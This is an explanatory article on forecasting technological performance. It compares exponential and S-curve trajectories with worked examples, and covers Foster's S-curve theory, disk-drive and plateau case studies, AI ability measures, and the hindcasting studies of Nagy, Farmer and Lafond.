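# Straight-Line and S-Curve Trajectories of Technological Performance, and Why Each Tenfold Gain Is Larger in Absolute Terms

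## Logarithmic scales, orders of magnitude and the two curves

Technological forecasters try to estimate how well a technology will perform in future years. They often use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. The measurements track a performance metric, such as the calculations per second that a computer delivers for each dollar of its price. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies that tested such forecasts against data, that much depends on the choice of curve. Forecasters have long chosen between two kinds of growth curve. Under an exponential law, performance improves by a constant percentage each year. Along an S-curve, it rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling. Tsai and colleagues counted sixteen uses of S-curves and nine of exponential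 laws in the studies they reviewed.

The first question for anyone using the two curves is which better describes real technologies. The second is when a forecaster can leave out the large, rapid jumps in performance that sometimes occur in a technology's early years, and when those jumps change a long-range forecast. The third concerns the size of the gains. On a steady exponential, each tenfold gain adds ten times as much performance, in the metric's own units, as the one before it. One explanation is that knowledge accumulates, so later inventors have more to work with. The question is how much of the pattern this explains and how much is arithmetic.

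### A metric that doubles every two years

Suppose that a computer bought today delivers one calculation per second for each dollar of its price, and that this figure doubles every two years. (Any real computer does far better, but small numbers keep the arithmetic visible.)

| Year | Performance | Absolute gain over two years | Relative gain over two years | Logarithm (base 10) of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
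| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | ×2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | ×2 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | ×2 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | ×2 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 32 | 16 | ×2 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 64 | 32 | ×2 | 1.81 |
| 14 | 128 | 64 | ×2 | 2.11 |
| 16 | 256 | 128 | ×2 | 2.41 |
| 18 | 512 | 256 | ×2 | 2.71 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 512 | ×2 | 3.01 |

The absolute gain is the difference between new and old performance, in the metric's own units, and the relative gain is the ratio of new to old. Here the relative gain is constant, while the absolute gain doubles from each row to the next. Performance therefore rises by 512 units in the last two years, compared with 511 in the eighteen years before them.

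When these numbers are plotted on an ordinary vertical axis 20 centimetres tall, running from 0 to 1,024, the point for year 10 sits about 6 millimetres above the bottom, and the last two years fill the upper 10 centimetres. The data contain no sudden take-off, although the chart appears to show one after a decade of stagnation. The position of the apparent bend depends on where the chart ends. A chart of only the first ten years, with an axis that stops at 32, shows the same bend near year 8, where the longer chart looks flat.

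A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios. The steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are all the same height. The axis has no zero, because repeatedly halving a positive number never produces zero. If such an axis runs from 1 to 1,024 over the same 20 centimetres, each doubling rises exactly 2 centimetres, and the eleven points lie on a straight line. Growth of this kind is therefore called a log-linear trend, meaning that it forms a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows time on a linear scale.

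A factor of ten is an order of magnitude. It takes about 3.32 doublings, since 2 raised to the power 3.32 is 10. If performance doubles every two years, a tenfold gain takes about 6.6 years, whatever the starting level. Starting from 1, performance reaches 10 after 6.6 years, 100 after 13.3 and 1,000 after 19.9, and the absolute gains in those three equal periods are 9, 90 and 900. A bank balance at a fixed interest rate grows in the same way without any learning, so the pattern does not explain why a technology would keep improving by a constant percentage.

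### The exponential curve

The formula for growth by a constant percentage is

P(t) = P₀·exp(gt)

Here P(t) is performance at time t, P₀ is performance at time zero, and g is the growth rate. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. In the doubling example P₀ is 1 and g is 0.347 per year, the natural logarithm of 2 divided by two years. The gain over a full year is somewhat larger than g suggests, about 41%, because growth compounds within the year. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

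ln P(t) = ln P₀ + gt

which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. The time needed for a tenfold gain is ln 10 divided by g, or 2.303/g.

Real rates differ widely. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, list fitted rates for eleven technologies. For the work a tractor engine gets from a gallon of fuel, g is 0.028, so a tenfold gain would take 83 years. For the number of transistors on a microprocessor, g is 0.363 and a tenfold gain would take 6.3 years, close to the invented metric above. For the resolution of magnetic resonance scanners at a given scanning time and cost, g is 0.475 and a tenfold gain would take just under five years.

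*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses the name "Generalized Moore's Law" for the claim that all technologies improve exponentially, each at its own roughly constant rate. The name refers to Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast for computer chips. The law describes the shape of the path, so a technology that improves slowly can follow it too.

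### The logistic curve

An S-curve needs a ceiling, and the standard formula for one is the logistic:

P(t) = C/(1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

C is the ceiling, which performance approaches but never passes. The inflection point, t₀, is the time when the absolute gain per year stops rising and starts to fall. At t₀, performance is exactly half of C. The steepness k determines how fast the transition happens. Tsai and colleagues write the same curve with L for the ceiling and b for the steepness.

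Well before t₀ the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. Drop the 1 and the formula becomes C·exp(k(t − t₀)), an exponential with growth rate k. Later the exponential term shrinks towards zero and P settles at C. The relative growth rate shows what happens in between:

growth rate at time t = k(1 − P/C)

At 1% of the ceiling, the technology still grows at 99% of its initial rate. This falls to 90% of the initial rate at 10% of the ceiling, 50% at half the ceiling, and 10% at 90% of the ceiling.

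On an ordinary axis this path is the familiar S. On a logarithmic axis it starts out straight, with slope k, then bends over as performance approaches the ceiling and ends up flat, without ever bending upwards. The inflection point is easy to see on the ordinary chart but doesn't stand out on the logarithmic one, where it is the point at which the slope has fallen to half of its initial value.

A logistic curve with the same starting value and initial growth rate as the doubling metric, and a ceiling of 1,000, reaches its inflection point just before year 20. After ten years the exponential is at 32 and the logistic at 31. After twenty years they are at 1,024 and 506, and after thirty at 32,768 and 970. A forecaster in year 10 would need measurements accurate to about 3% to notice any difference, and real performance data are seldom that precise.

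Tsai and colleagues describe another S-curve, the Gompertz curve, which has the formula C·exp(−a·exp(−bt)), where a and b are constants, and reaches its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling rather than the logistic's 50%. Its relative growth rate falls from the start, so it has no straight stretch on a logarithmic axis. An early straight line is a property of the logistic and its close relatives, so a forecaster who has fitted only the logistic cannot rule out S-curves in general.

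### Performance, effort and adoption

Writers on technology draw the same S-curve on two different charts. The one described so far plots performance against time. The other plots performance against research effort, measured for example in money spent or years of researchers' work. Where the curve flattens on this second chart, each further unit of effort yields less improvement. A field with steeply diminishing returns can still improve by a constant percentage each year if its budget grows fast enough. Performance can also level off over time because funding runs out, even when the technology is far from any technical ceiling.

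Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Some economists treat cumulative production as an indirect measure of total effort, including design improvements and investment in machinery as well as practice on the factory floor. If each doubling cuts cost by 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, and a chart of cost against time is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If annual output then stays constant, cumulative production takes longer and longer to double, and the line flattens even though Wright's law still holds exactly. Singh and colleagues point out that Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law are mathematically equivalent as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. Data from such a period cannot show whether the fall in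 cost depends on time or on production.

*Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) describes the adoption curve as the number of users plotted against time, and reports that nearly all modern theories of adoption include an S-curve. The curve has a ceiling by definition, since users cannot outnumber the people who could adopt the product. Performance has no such built-in limit, and cars can keep improving after every household owns one.

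The theories of adoption that Woo and Magee review show that the same S-shaped adoption curve can arise whether a product never changes or keeps improving by a constant percentage each year, so the curve reveals little about performance. In the epidemic model, existing users influence others to take up the product. The number of new users each year is proportional to both the number of existing users and the share of people still without the product, which produces a logistic curve. The basic version assumes that the product never changes. In a different model, the product improves, and each consumer buys it once it is good enough or cheap enough to meet their threshold. If performance follows a log-linear trend and consumers' thresholds form a bell curve along the logarithmic axis, adoption grows slowly among the few least demanding consumers, quickly through the large middle group and slowly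 again among the few most demanding, which also produces an S-curve.

Woo and Magee also tested whether the underlying technology improves more slowly once adoption is well advanced, as it should if competition among new firms drives improvement and then eases. They used data on 18 products in the United States, from the automobile and the washing machine to the tablet computer. For each product, they fitted one rate of improvement to the years up to 10% adoption and another to the years up to 50%. The rate was lower over the longer period for ten products and higher for eight. Chance alone would produce ten or more lower rates about four times in ten. They concluded that adoption slows because markets fill up, while performance keeps improving.

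That conclusion is stronger than their test supports. The longer period contains the shorter one, which makes any change between them harder to detect. It also ends at 50% adoption, roughly where an adoption curve heading for 100% is steepest, so the test stops before the curve begins to flatten. Five of the ten declines come from a single technology, the electric motor, though Woo and Magee got the same result when they left out technologies shared by several products. They have better evidence for influence in the opposite direction, from technological improvement to adoption. Products whose technology improved faster went from 0% to 10% adoption more quickly, and the link weakened at higher levels of adoption.

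### Two measures of AI ability

AI systems have no obvious counterpart to calculations per second per dollar, and forecasters often rely on one of two constructed measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI-testing organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are and does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. That curve describes one model at one moment, so it is not evidence about whether progress over time follows an S-curve. In May 2026 METR marked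 values above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates for each model from its results on a pool of 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum. At launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a tenfold gain in time horizon corresponds to about 17 points from any starting point, so exponential growth in time horizon appears as a straight line when ECI is plotted on an ordinary axis.

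Equal steps on a chart are not necessarily equally hard to achieve on either measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems from their results on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

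## The S-curve account of a technology's life

The logistic formula describes an S-shaped path but doesn't explain why a technology should follow one. Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, gave the best-known explanation in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, which offered managers the S-curve as a forecasting tool. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize his account as a period of learning followed by diminishing returns, a cycle that repeats with the next technology. Foster's main interest was competition between companies. In a 2008 Consulting Magazine interview, *guru built for destruction*, he linked changes in industry leadership to the periods when one technology replaces another.

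### Foster's argument

Foster plotted performance against cumulative research effort. His argument has four premises:

1. Early work on a technology yields little, because researchers lack basic knowledge.
2. Once they settle on a basic design, the same amount of work yields much more.
3. Every basic design has a physical limit, and work close to that limit yields less and less.
4. A technology with a different basic design has a different limit, which may be much higher.

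In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture for management students at MIT, Murray (2008) gives reasons for this pattern. In the early years many experiments fail, and the people with the necessary skills and knowledge have not yet come together. Foster's example was the artificial heart, and Murray's chart for it plots the weeks recipients survived against cumulative laboratory-years of work. After designers agree on an overall architecture, the remaining problems are narrower and easier to define. Companies commit money and staff, and engineers can reuse what they have learned. Eventually the architecture itself limits further progress, as the power of the wind limits a sailing ship however skilled its builders are.

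Foster combines the last two premises to conclude that a rival with a new technology eventually overtakes a company that stays with the old one. The company spends more and more on small improvements, while the rival gets large improvements from a technology that may still perform worse. Management writers call the move to a new S-curve a technological discontinuity, even when performance does not jump at the switch.

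Phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in paints and soft plastics, is one of the few examples with figures for research effort. Murray reports that scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms spent about 100 person-years between 1940 and 1958 on better ways of making it from naphthalene, and the yield improved steadily. Between 1958 and 1972 they spent another 70 person-years and achieved little, and eventually progress stopped. Chemistry limits the yield because a naphthalene molecule has ten carbon atoms and a phthalic anhydride molecule has eight, so the process always wastes two. A pound of naphthalene makes at most about 1.2 pounds of the product. A pound of orthoxylene, which has eight carbon atoms per molecule, makes up to 1.4 pounds.

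Orthoxylene had a higher limit, but it was too expensive to be the better choice until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining made it more plentiful. Foster's four premises don't include price, so a manager cannot use them to work out when a switch will pay. A limit on one design also doesn't guarantee that a better design exists, or that anyone will find it soon. The succession in this industry was unusually easy to foresee because chemists already knew of orthoxylene.

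### Effort or time on the horizontal axis

A simple formula connects Foster's chart with a chart of performance against time. If performance P is a function f of cumulative effort E, then

dP/dt = f′(E) × dE/dt

Here f′(E) is the slope of Foster's curve and dE/dt is the effort per year. The chart against time has the same shape as the chart against effort only if effort per year stays constant. It was roughly constant for phthalic anhydride. The firms spent about 5.6 person-years per year during steady improvement and 5.0 during stagnation, so a cut in research cannot explain much of the slowdown.

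When effort changes, plotting performance against time can lead to the opposite conclusion from plotting it against effort. Suppose a technology has a ceiling of 100 and follows a logistic curve in effort, with its inflection point at 100 person-years and a steepness of 0.05 per person-year. A firm with ten researchers reaches a performance of 50 in year 10. If it keeps all ten, it reaches 99 in year 20. If its managers decide in year 10 that the technology is mature and leave one researcher on it, the firm reaches only 62 by year 20. Performance plotted against time then flattens well below the true ceiling, so the managers seem to have been right. Plotted against effort, the same data end just past the steepest part of the curve, where further work would still have brought large gains.

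Disk drives show how the choice of axis matters in real data. Murray reproduces an analysis by Clayton Christensen, a management researcher at Harvard, of every disk-drive model introduced worldwide between 1970 and 1989. Areal density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk, rose by an average of 34% a year, or about 260-fold over the period, with no sign of an S-curve. When Christensen plotted density against engineering effort instead of time, the improvement per unit of effort was increasing.

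An increase of that kind would fit the lower half of one of Foster's curves and a steady exponential equally well. If performance grows at a steady 34% a year, the absolute gain also grows by 34% a year, so the gain per engineer rises unless the number of engineers grows at least as fast. Christensen's chart therefore does not show whether the disk-drive industry was far from its ceiling in 1989 or had no ceiling that mattered.

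Firms rarely publish figures for effort, and some charts with "effort" on the axis plot time instead. One of Murray's examples plots the data rate of instruments that send measurements up from the bottom of an oil well. Its horizontal axis counts product generations of about three years each, so it would not reflect any change in the size of the research teams.

The performance figures can also create a false plateau. American approvals of new drugs fell after the late 1990s while research spending rose, and many observers saw an industry in decline. Murray gives several reasons for caution. Regulators had been clearing a backlog in the late 1990s, so approvals in those years were unusually high. Part of the increase in spending came from inflation in the cost of biomedical research. The count of approvals also leaves out new uses that doctors and firms find for a drug after its launch, which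 bring in a large share of the revenue from many drugs.

### Whether a firm can tell that its technology has matured

Foster meant the S-curve to help a company decide when to abandon one technology for another. Christensen tested whether it could do this in two 1992 papers on disk drives. He treated components and architectures separately, because a manufacturer can improve a single part of a drive or change how all the parts fit together.

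The first paper covered components such as the read/write head, where manufacturers moved from ferrite to thin-film designs. Christensen found that components did follow S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different firms, with some getting far more performance out of an existing component than their competitors did. He argued that forecasting that a technology is maturing may cause a lack of progress rather than result from it, as with the managers who kept one researcher. Established firms were better than entrants at developing new components. Firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old components.

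This is strong evidence against treating the flattening of a firm's own curve as a signal to switch. If physical limits alone caused the flattening, firms with the same component should have reached similar levels. Both strategies existed in the computer industry at the same time. According to Murray, IBM made four radical improvements for every three incremental ones, while Hewlett-Packard made four incremental improvements for every radical one.

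Late improvements in an old technology make the decision harder still. Murray cites Snow's 2008 work on carburettors, which mixed fuel with air in older car engines. During the 1980s, cars with carburettors became more fuel-efficient relative to the average car, even as electronic fuel injection was replacing carburettors. Engineers may have improved the carburettor in response to the threat. Or manufacturers may have kept carburettors mainly in small cars, which use less fuel anyway, so that the average fuel economy of cars with carburettors rose without any improvement in the device.

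Christensen's results for architectures gave Foster more support. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), he found that new entrants had an attacker's advantage in architectural changes, such as the moves from 14-inch to 8-inch and then to 5.25-inch disk drives. This advantage had more to do with customers than with physical limits. Christensen and Rosenbloom (2014), in *Explaining the Attacker’s Advantage*, report that entrants led in technologies that served new groups of users, whose needs differed from those of established customers. They add that performance can improve faster than established customers require, which later allows the entrants to win those customers too.

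An example shows how this differs from Foster's account. Suppose that established customers need 100 units of storage, and that their needs grow by 20% a year. The old architecture provides 200 units and the new one 60, and both improve by 50% a year. The new architecture never catches up with the old one, so a company watching for their performance curves to cross would never see it happen. But the new architecture meets the customers' needs after about 2.3 years, and from then on they may prefer it because it is smaller or cheaper.

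By Christensen's findings, therefore, the S-curve is more useful for describing a whole industry than for planning within one firm. Murray takes a similar view and recommends using the curve to prompt discussion. Both judgements concern managers' decisions. A forecaster who only wants to know how an industry's best products will perform can ignore the differences between firms, but still needs to know whether the industry's path is S-shaped.

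### A single S or a series of steps

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using 14 technologies from four markets: computer memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. They compared each technology's performance over time with the standard account, in which a new technology follows a single S-curve that starts below the old technology's curve, crosses it once and ends above it.

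The results contradicted that account. Performance tended to stay level for long periods and then improve sharply, so its path looked more like an irregular staircase than a single S. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, while the performance curves of others never crossed. A level stretch may therefore be only a pause, and a manager who mistook the first one for the top of an S-curve could give up on a technology that still had most of its improvement ahead.

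Whether a technology follows a single S-curve depends on what counts as one technology. If every renewed improvement marks the start of a new technology, the single S-curve theory can't be disproved, because any second rise belongs to a different curve. Sood and Tellis avoided this circularity by defining a technology by its scientific principle. On their definition, plasma and liquid-crystal displays are different technologies, but an improved liquid-crystal panel is the same technology as an ordinary one. Murray starts a new S-curve whenever engineers introduce a new component or a new architecture. By that definition, some of the steps in Sood and Tellis's data could be separate S-curves, and the same measurements might support Foster.

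Their definition is useful to forecasters because they can identify the technology before seeing how it performs. The sample is narrow, however. All four markets are in computing and electronics, where companies release new models at intervals, so some of the steps may reflect the timing of product launches. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2014) describes a larger study of seven markets over several decades, whose results also did not always match the most common theories.

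### How successive S-curves can form a straight line

An industry's performance can follow a log-linear trend even if every technology in it follows an S-curve. This happens when new technologies take over as old ones approach their ceilings. The forecaster's chart then shows the best performance available from any technology, so the individual ceilings barely appear.

Three hypothetical technologies, A, B and C, have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000. Each follows a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.5 per year, and their inflection points fall in years 5, 15 and 25.

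| Year | A | B | C | Best available | Logarithm (base 10) of best | Best available if C is ten years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.55 | 9.2 | 0.97 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 50 | 1.70 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 92 | 1.97 | 92 |
| 25 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 | 2.70 | 99 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 924 | 2.97 | 100 |

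B overtakes A at about year 10.5, when A has reached 94% of its ceiling. C overtakes B ten years later. The best available performance rises tenfold between years 10 and 20 and again between years 20 and 30. On a logarithmic axis it wobbles, because each technology climbs quickly and then slows. But it stays within a factor of about 1.5 of a straight line, and with real measurements a forecaster could easily mistake the wobble for noise.

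The slope of that line does not depend on how fast any single technology improves. If each ceiling is m times the previous one and a new technology arrives every T years, the long-run growth rate is

g = ln m / T

In the example, m is 10 and T is 10 years, so g is 0.23 and performance grows by about 26% a year. A young technology on one of these curves grows faster, by up to 65% a year. A forecaster who extended B's early growth rate into the following decades would therefore greatly overestimate performance, even though C arrives exactly when it is needed.

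The example assumes that each technology arrives on schedule, that it starts from about the level its predecessor has reached, and that the ceilings rise by a constant ratio. If the ceilings were instead 10, 20 and 30, the industry would gain about ten units per decade, and the path would be roughly straight on an ordinary axis and flatten on a logarithmic one. Successive S-curves can thus explain how a log-linear trend continues past the limits of particular technologies, but they don't explain why the trend is log-linear, because the example builds that in by spacing the ceilings tenfold apart.

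The same spacing produces the absolute gains in the best available performance, which rises by 83 units in the second decade and by 832 in the third. The example includes no way for the engineers working on C to learn from those who worked on B.

The last column of the table delays C's whole curve by ten years. Performance rises only from 92 to 100 between years 20 and 30, whereas on the original trend it would have reached 924. Once C takes over, growth returns to its old rate, but the industry remains ten years behind. The same stall occurs if C appears on time but begins so far below B that it needs an extra decade to catch up. Such delays can happen even after the basic invention. The super-absorbent polymers in disposable nappies, for example, were patented in 1966 but not introduced until 1974, according to Murray.

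### When the next technology is late

The record for artificial light intensity is an extreme case of a late successor. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), the record stayed level for 17 years from 1943. Lasers then raised it by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, an average of more than fourfold a year. In 1976 the record stalled again, for 19 years. A forecaster extending the laser trend from 1976 would have expected almost twelve more orders of magnitude by the mid-1990s.

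Laser pulses had become intense enough to damage the material that amplified them. In 1985, Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou published a way to avoid this by stretching each pulse before amplifying it and compressing it afterwards. In AI Impacts' data, the record did not start to rise again until about ten years later. A new method arrived, as Foster's theory would suggest, but much too late to keep the record on its earlier trend.

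Aircraft speed is a less extreme example. A British Gloster Meteor set a record of 975 km/h in 1945, and an American YF-12 raised it to about 3,330 km/h in 1965. The SR-71, a closely related reconnaissance aircraft, reached about 3,530 km/h in 1976, and no crewed jet has officially flown faster in the fifty years since. If the record had kept growing after 1976 at its average rate for 1945 to 1965, it would now be about 76,000 km/h, nearly twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. That growth had to end at some point, but it ended well before any limit on human flight, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber's wing, had already reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. Air forces had less reason to pay for faster crewed aircraft once missiles and satellites could do much of the same work, so reduced effort probably explains part of the plateau.

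AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-run technological trends, found many more cases of this kind. In eleven series of measurements, it identified 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. The plateaus cover a little under half of the years in the data. The land speed record paused for 12 years from 1909, for 24 from 1939 and for 27 from 1970. The longest bridge span did not grow for 45 years after 1937, and the tallest structure did not get taller for 46 years after 1963. Progress resumed after most of the plateaus, often after an interval that no one could have predicted from the earlier trend.

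These figures do not show how often technologies in general stall. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, and included two periods when the energy of particle accelerators was still rising, but more slowly. Several of the series came from its own search for sudden jumps, so they are more likely to be irregular. A record also stays level by definition until someone breaks it. Large-sample studies of exponential trends are a better guide to what is typical, but even a few real plateaus are enough to show that successors do not reliably arrive on time.

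AI Impacts suggests several causes of plateaus besides physical limits. Engineers may have perfected a basic design without yet finding a new one, which is close to Foster's explanation. Regulation can also hold a technology back, as can limits on the size of the system in which people use it. Several of the plateaus coincide with the Second World War, when governments redirected research to other purposes. Falling fuel prices may remove the incentive to build more efficient tractors. In AI Impacts' data, the average fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not begun to improve again by 1970, when the series ends. A single fitted rate, such as the 2.8% a year that Woo and Magee report for a similar measure, would hide such a long pause.

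## Evidence for straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Judging whether a constant percentage rate of improvement is a safe forecast requires data on many technologies, because anyone can pick a single example that stalled or one that didn't. Since about 2010, several groups of researchers have collected records for dozens of technologies and measured how well simple rules would have forecast them. Their results favour straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but depend heavily on which technologies they included and what they measured.

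### Formulas tested on the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasting to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can follow past data closely and still forecast badly.

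The records ran for 10 to 39 years and covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products, including beer. The metric was inflation-adjusted unit cost. Two of the six formulas were the generalised Moore's law, which forecasts cost from time, and Wright's law, which forecasts it from cumulative production. An engineer named Goddard proposed a third, which relates cost to the current year's production, so that only economies of scale matter. The other three were variants or combinations of these. One that combined Moore's law with Wright's matched the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

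Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Goddard's formula was clearly worse for short forecasts. But forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and actual cost, then took the square root of that logarithm. The square root started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 with each additional year of forecasting. With base-10 logarithms, a typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

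The comparison shows that exponential forecasts work reasonably well over one or two decades. Because none of the six formulas was an S-curve, it can't tell us whether exponential forecasts are more accurate than S-curve forecasts.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared Moore's law and Wright's law again, using 51 technologies and a different statistical model. Their Wright's law forecasts used the actual production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would not have, yet were only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. When one law's forecast was too low, the other's usually was too, as expected when production grows exponentially. A forecast of the cost at a given date is therefore nearly as accurate when it is based on time alone.

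### How fast different technologies improve

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen clearly enough to pass a statistical test. Some of their rates, converted to percentages, are:

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 2.7 |
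| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% | 4.0 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 4.6 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 5.1 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% | 19 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 23 |
| Geothermal electricity | 26 | 5% | 46 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 2% | over 100 |

Only five of the 53 technologies, the top four in the table and the laser diode, became cheaper by 30% a year or more. The other 48, most of them industrial chemicals, became cheaper by no more than about 12% a year. People who judge technological progress by computers are therefore generalizing from exceptionally fast cases. Many more technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year than improve that quickly.

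Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, found a similar range using measures of performance instead of cost. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (2008), a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he reported exponential progress in more than 40 long-term cases, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year.

His group later examined 28 technological domains, each a body of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) plotted the logarithm of performance against time and found a good straight-line fit in all 28. They judged the fits by r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and by two tests of statistical significance. When they replaced time with the number of patents in the domain, fewer than half of the fits were as good. Performance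 grew exponentially even in domains where patenting did not.

However, a good fit is weak evidence against an S-curve, because almost any series that keeps rising fits a straight line fairly well. For example, the earlier logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 97% of that ceiling after thirty years, yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms of its values at five-year intervals has an r² of about 0.94. A researcher could see the bend in the pattern of errors around the line, but not from r² alone.

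Singh and colleagues extended the approach to almost every technology that appears in American patents, which they sorted into 1,757 domains. Only 30 domains had measured rates, so they estimated the rest from the position of each domain's patents in the patent citation network. The estimated rates of improvement run from 1.9% a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 228.8%, for network management software. In a summary of the work, ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, noted that more than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year.

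In the 30 domains with measurements, the correlation between the estimates and the logarithms of the measured rates was 0.8, so the patents account for roughly two-thirds of the variation. The estimates can distinguish a fast domain from a slow one, but individual estimates can be far off. The method also produces only one rate for each domain, so it doesn't show whether that rate stays constant.

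### A forecast with its error band

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far a forecaster should trust an extended trend. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative when cost falls), and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, a shock permanently affects later costs because each year's cost starts from the previous year's, whereas the usual method of fitting one fixed line through the data assumes that a shock has no effect on later years. The random walk forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value of y plus τ times the estimated μ.

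If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of the forecast is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, and it exceeds the first when the forecast covers more years than the data. Ten years of data are therefore a reasonable basis for a five-year forecast but a poor one for a thirty-year forecast, even if the technology never leaves its trend.

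Farmer and Lafond tested this formula on 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each made from only six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. One reason is that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so the shocks don't cancel out as quickly. Farmer and Lafond added a constant θ for this tendency, which changes the expected squared error to

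K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

They set θ at 0.63 to make the formula match the observed errors, so the match in overall size doesn't independently confirm the formula. It is more impressive that a single constant works for nearly all horizons from one to twenty years.

Solar modules make a convenient example. They cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, in that year's dollars. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead, the logarithm of cost should fall by 1.0, which multiplies the price by 0.37 and gives 30 cents. The term τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0. With θ at 0.63, the expected squared error is 0.53, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.73. Two standard deviations in each direction correspond to multiplying or dividing the price by 4.3, so the 95% band for 2023 runs from 7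 cents to $1.29. The same calculation for other years gives:

| Forecast for | Central forecast | 95% band | Chance of a price above 82 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 5% |

The band for 2030 spans a factor of about 60, which is too wide for an investor who needs to know the price. But the chance that modules will be no cheaper than in 2013 shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead, because the downward trend accumulates faster than the noise. The forecast therefore predicts the direction of price changes more reliably than their size. In the decade after 2013, module prices fell faster than the central forecast but stayed inside the band.

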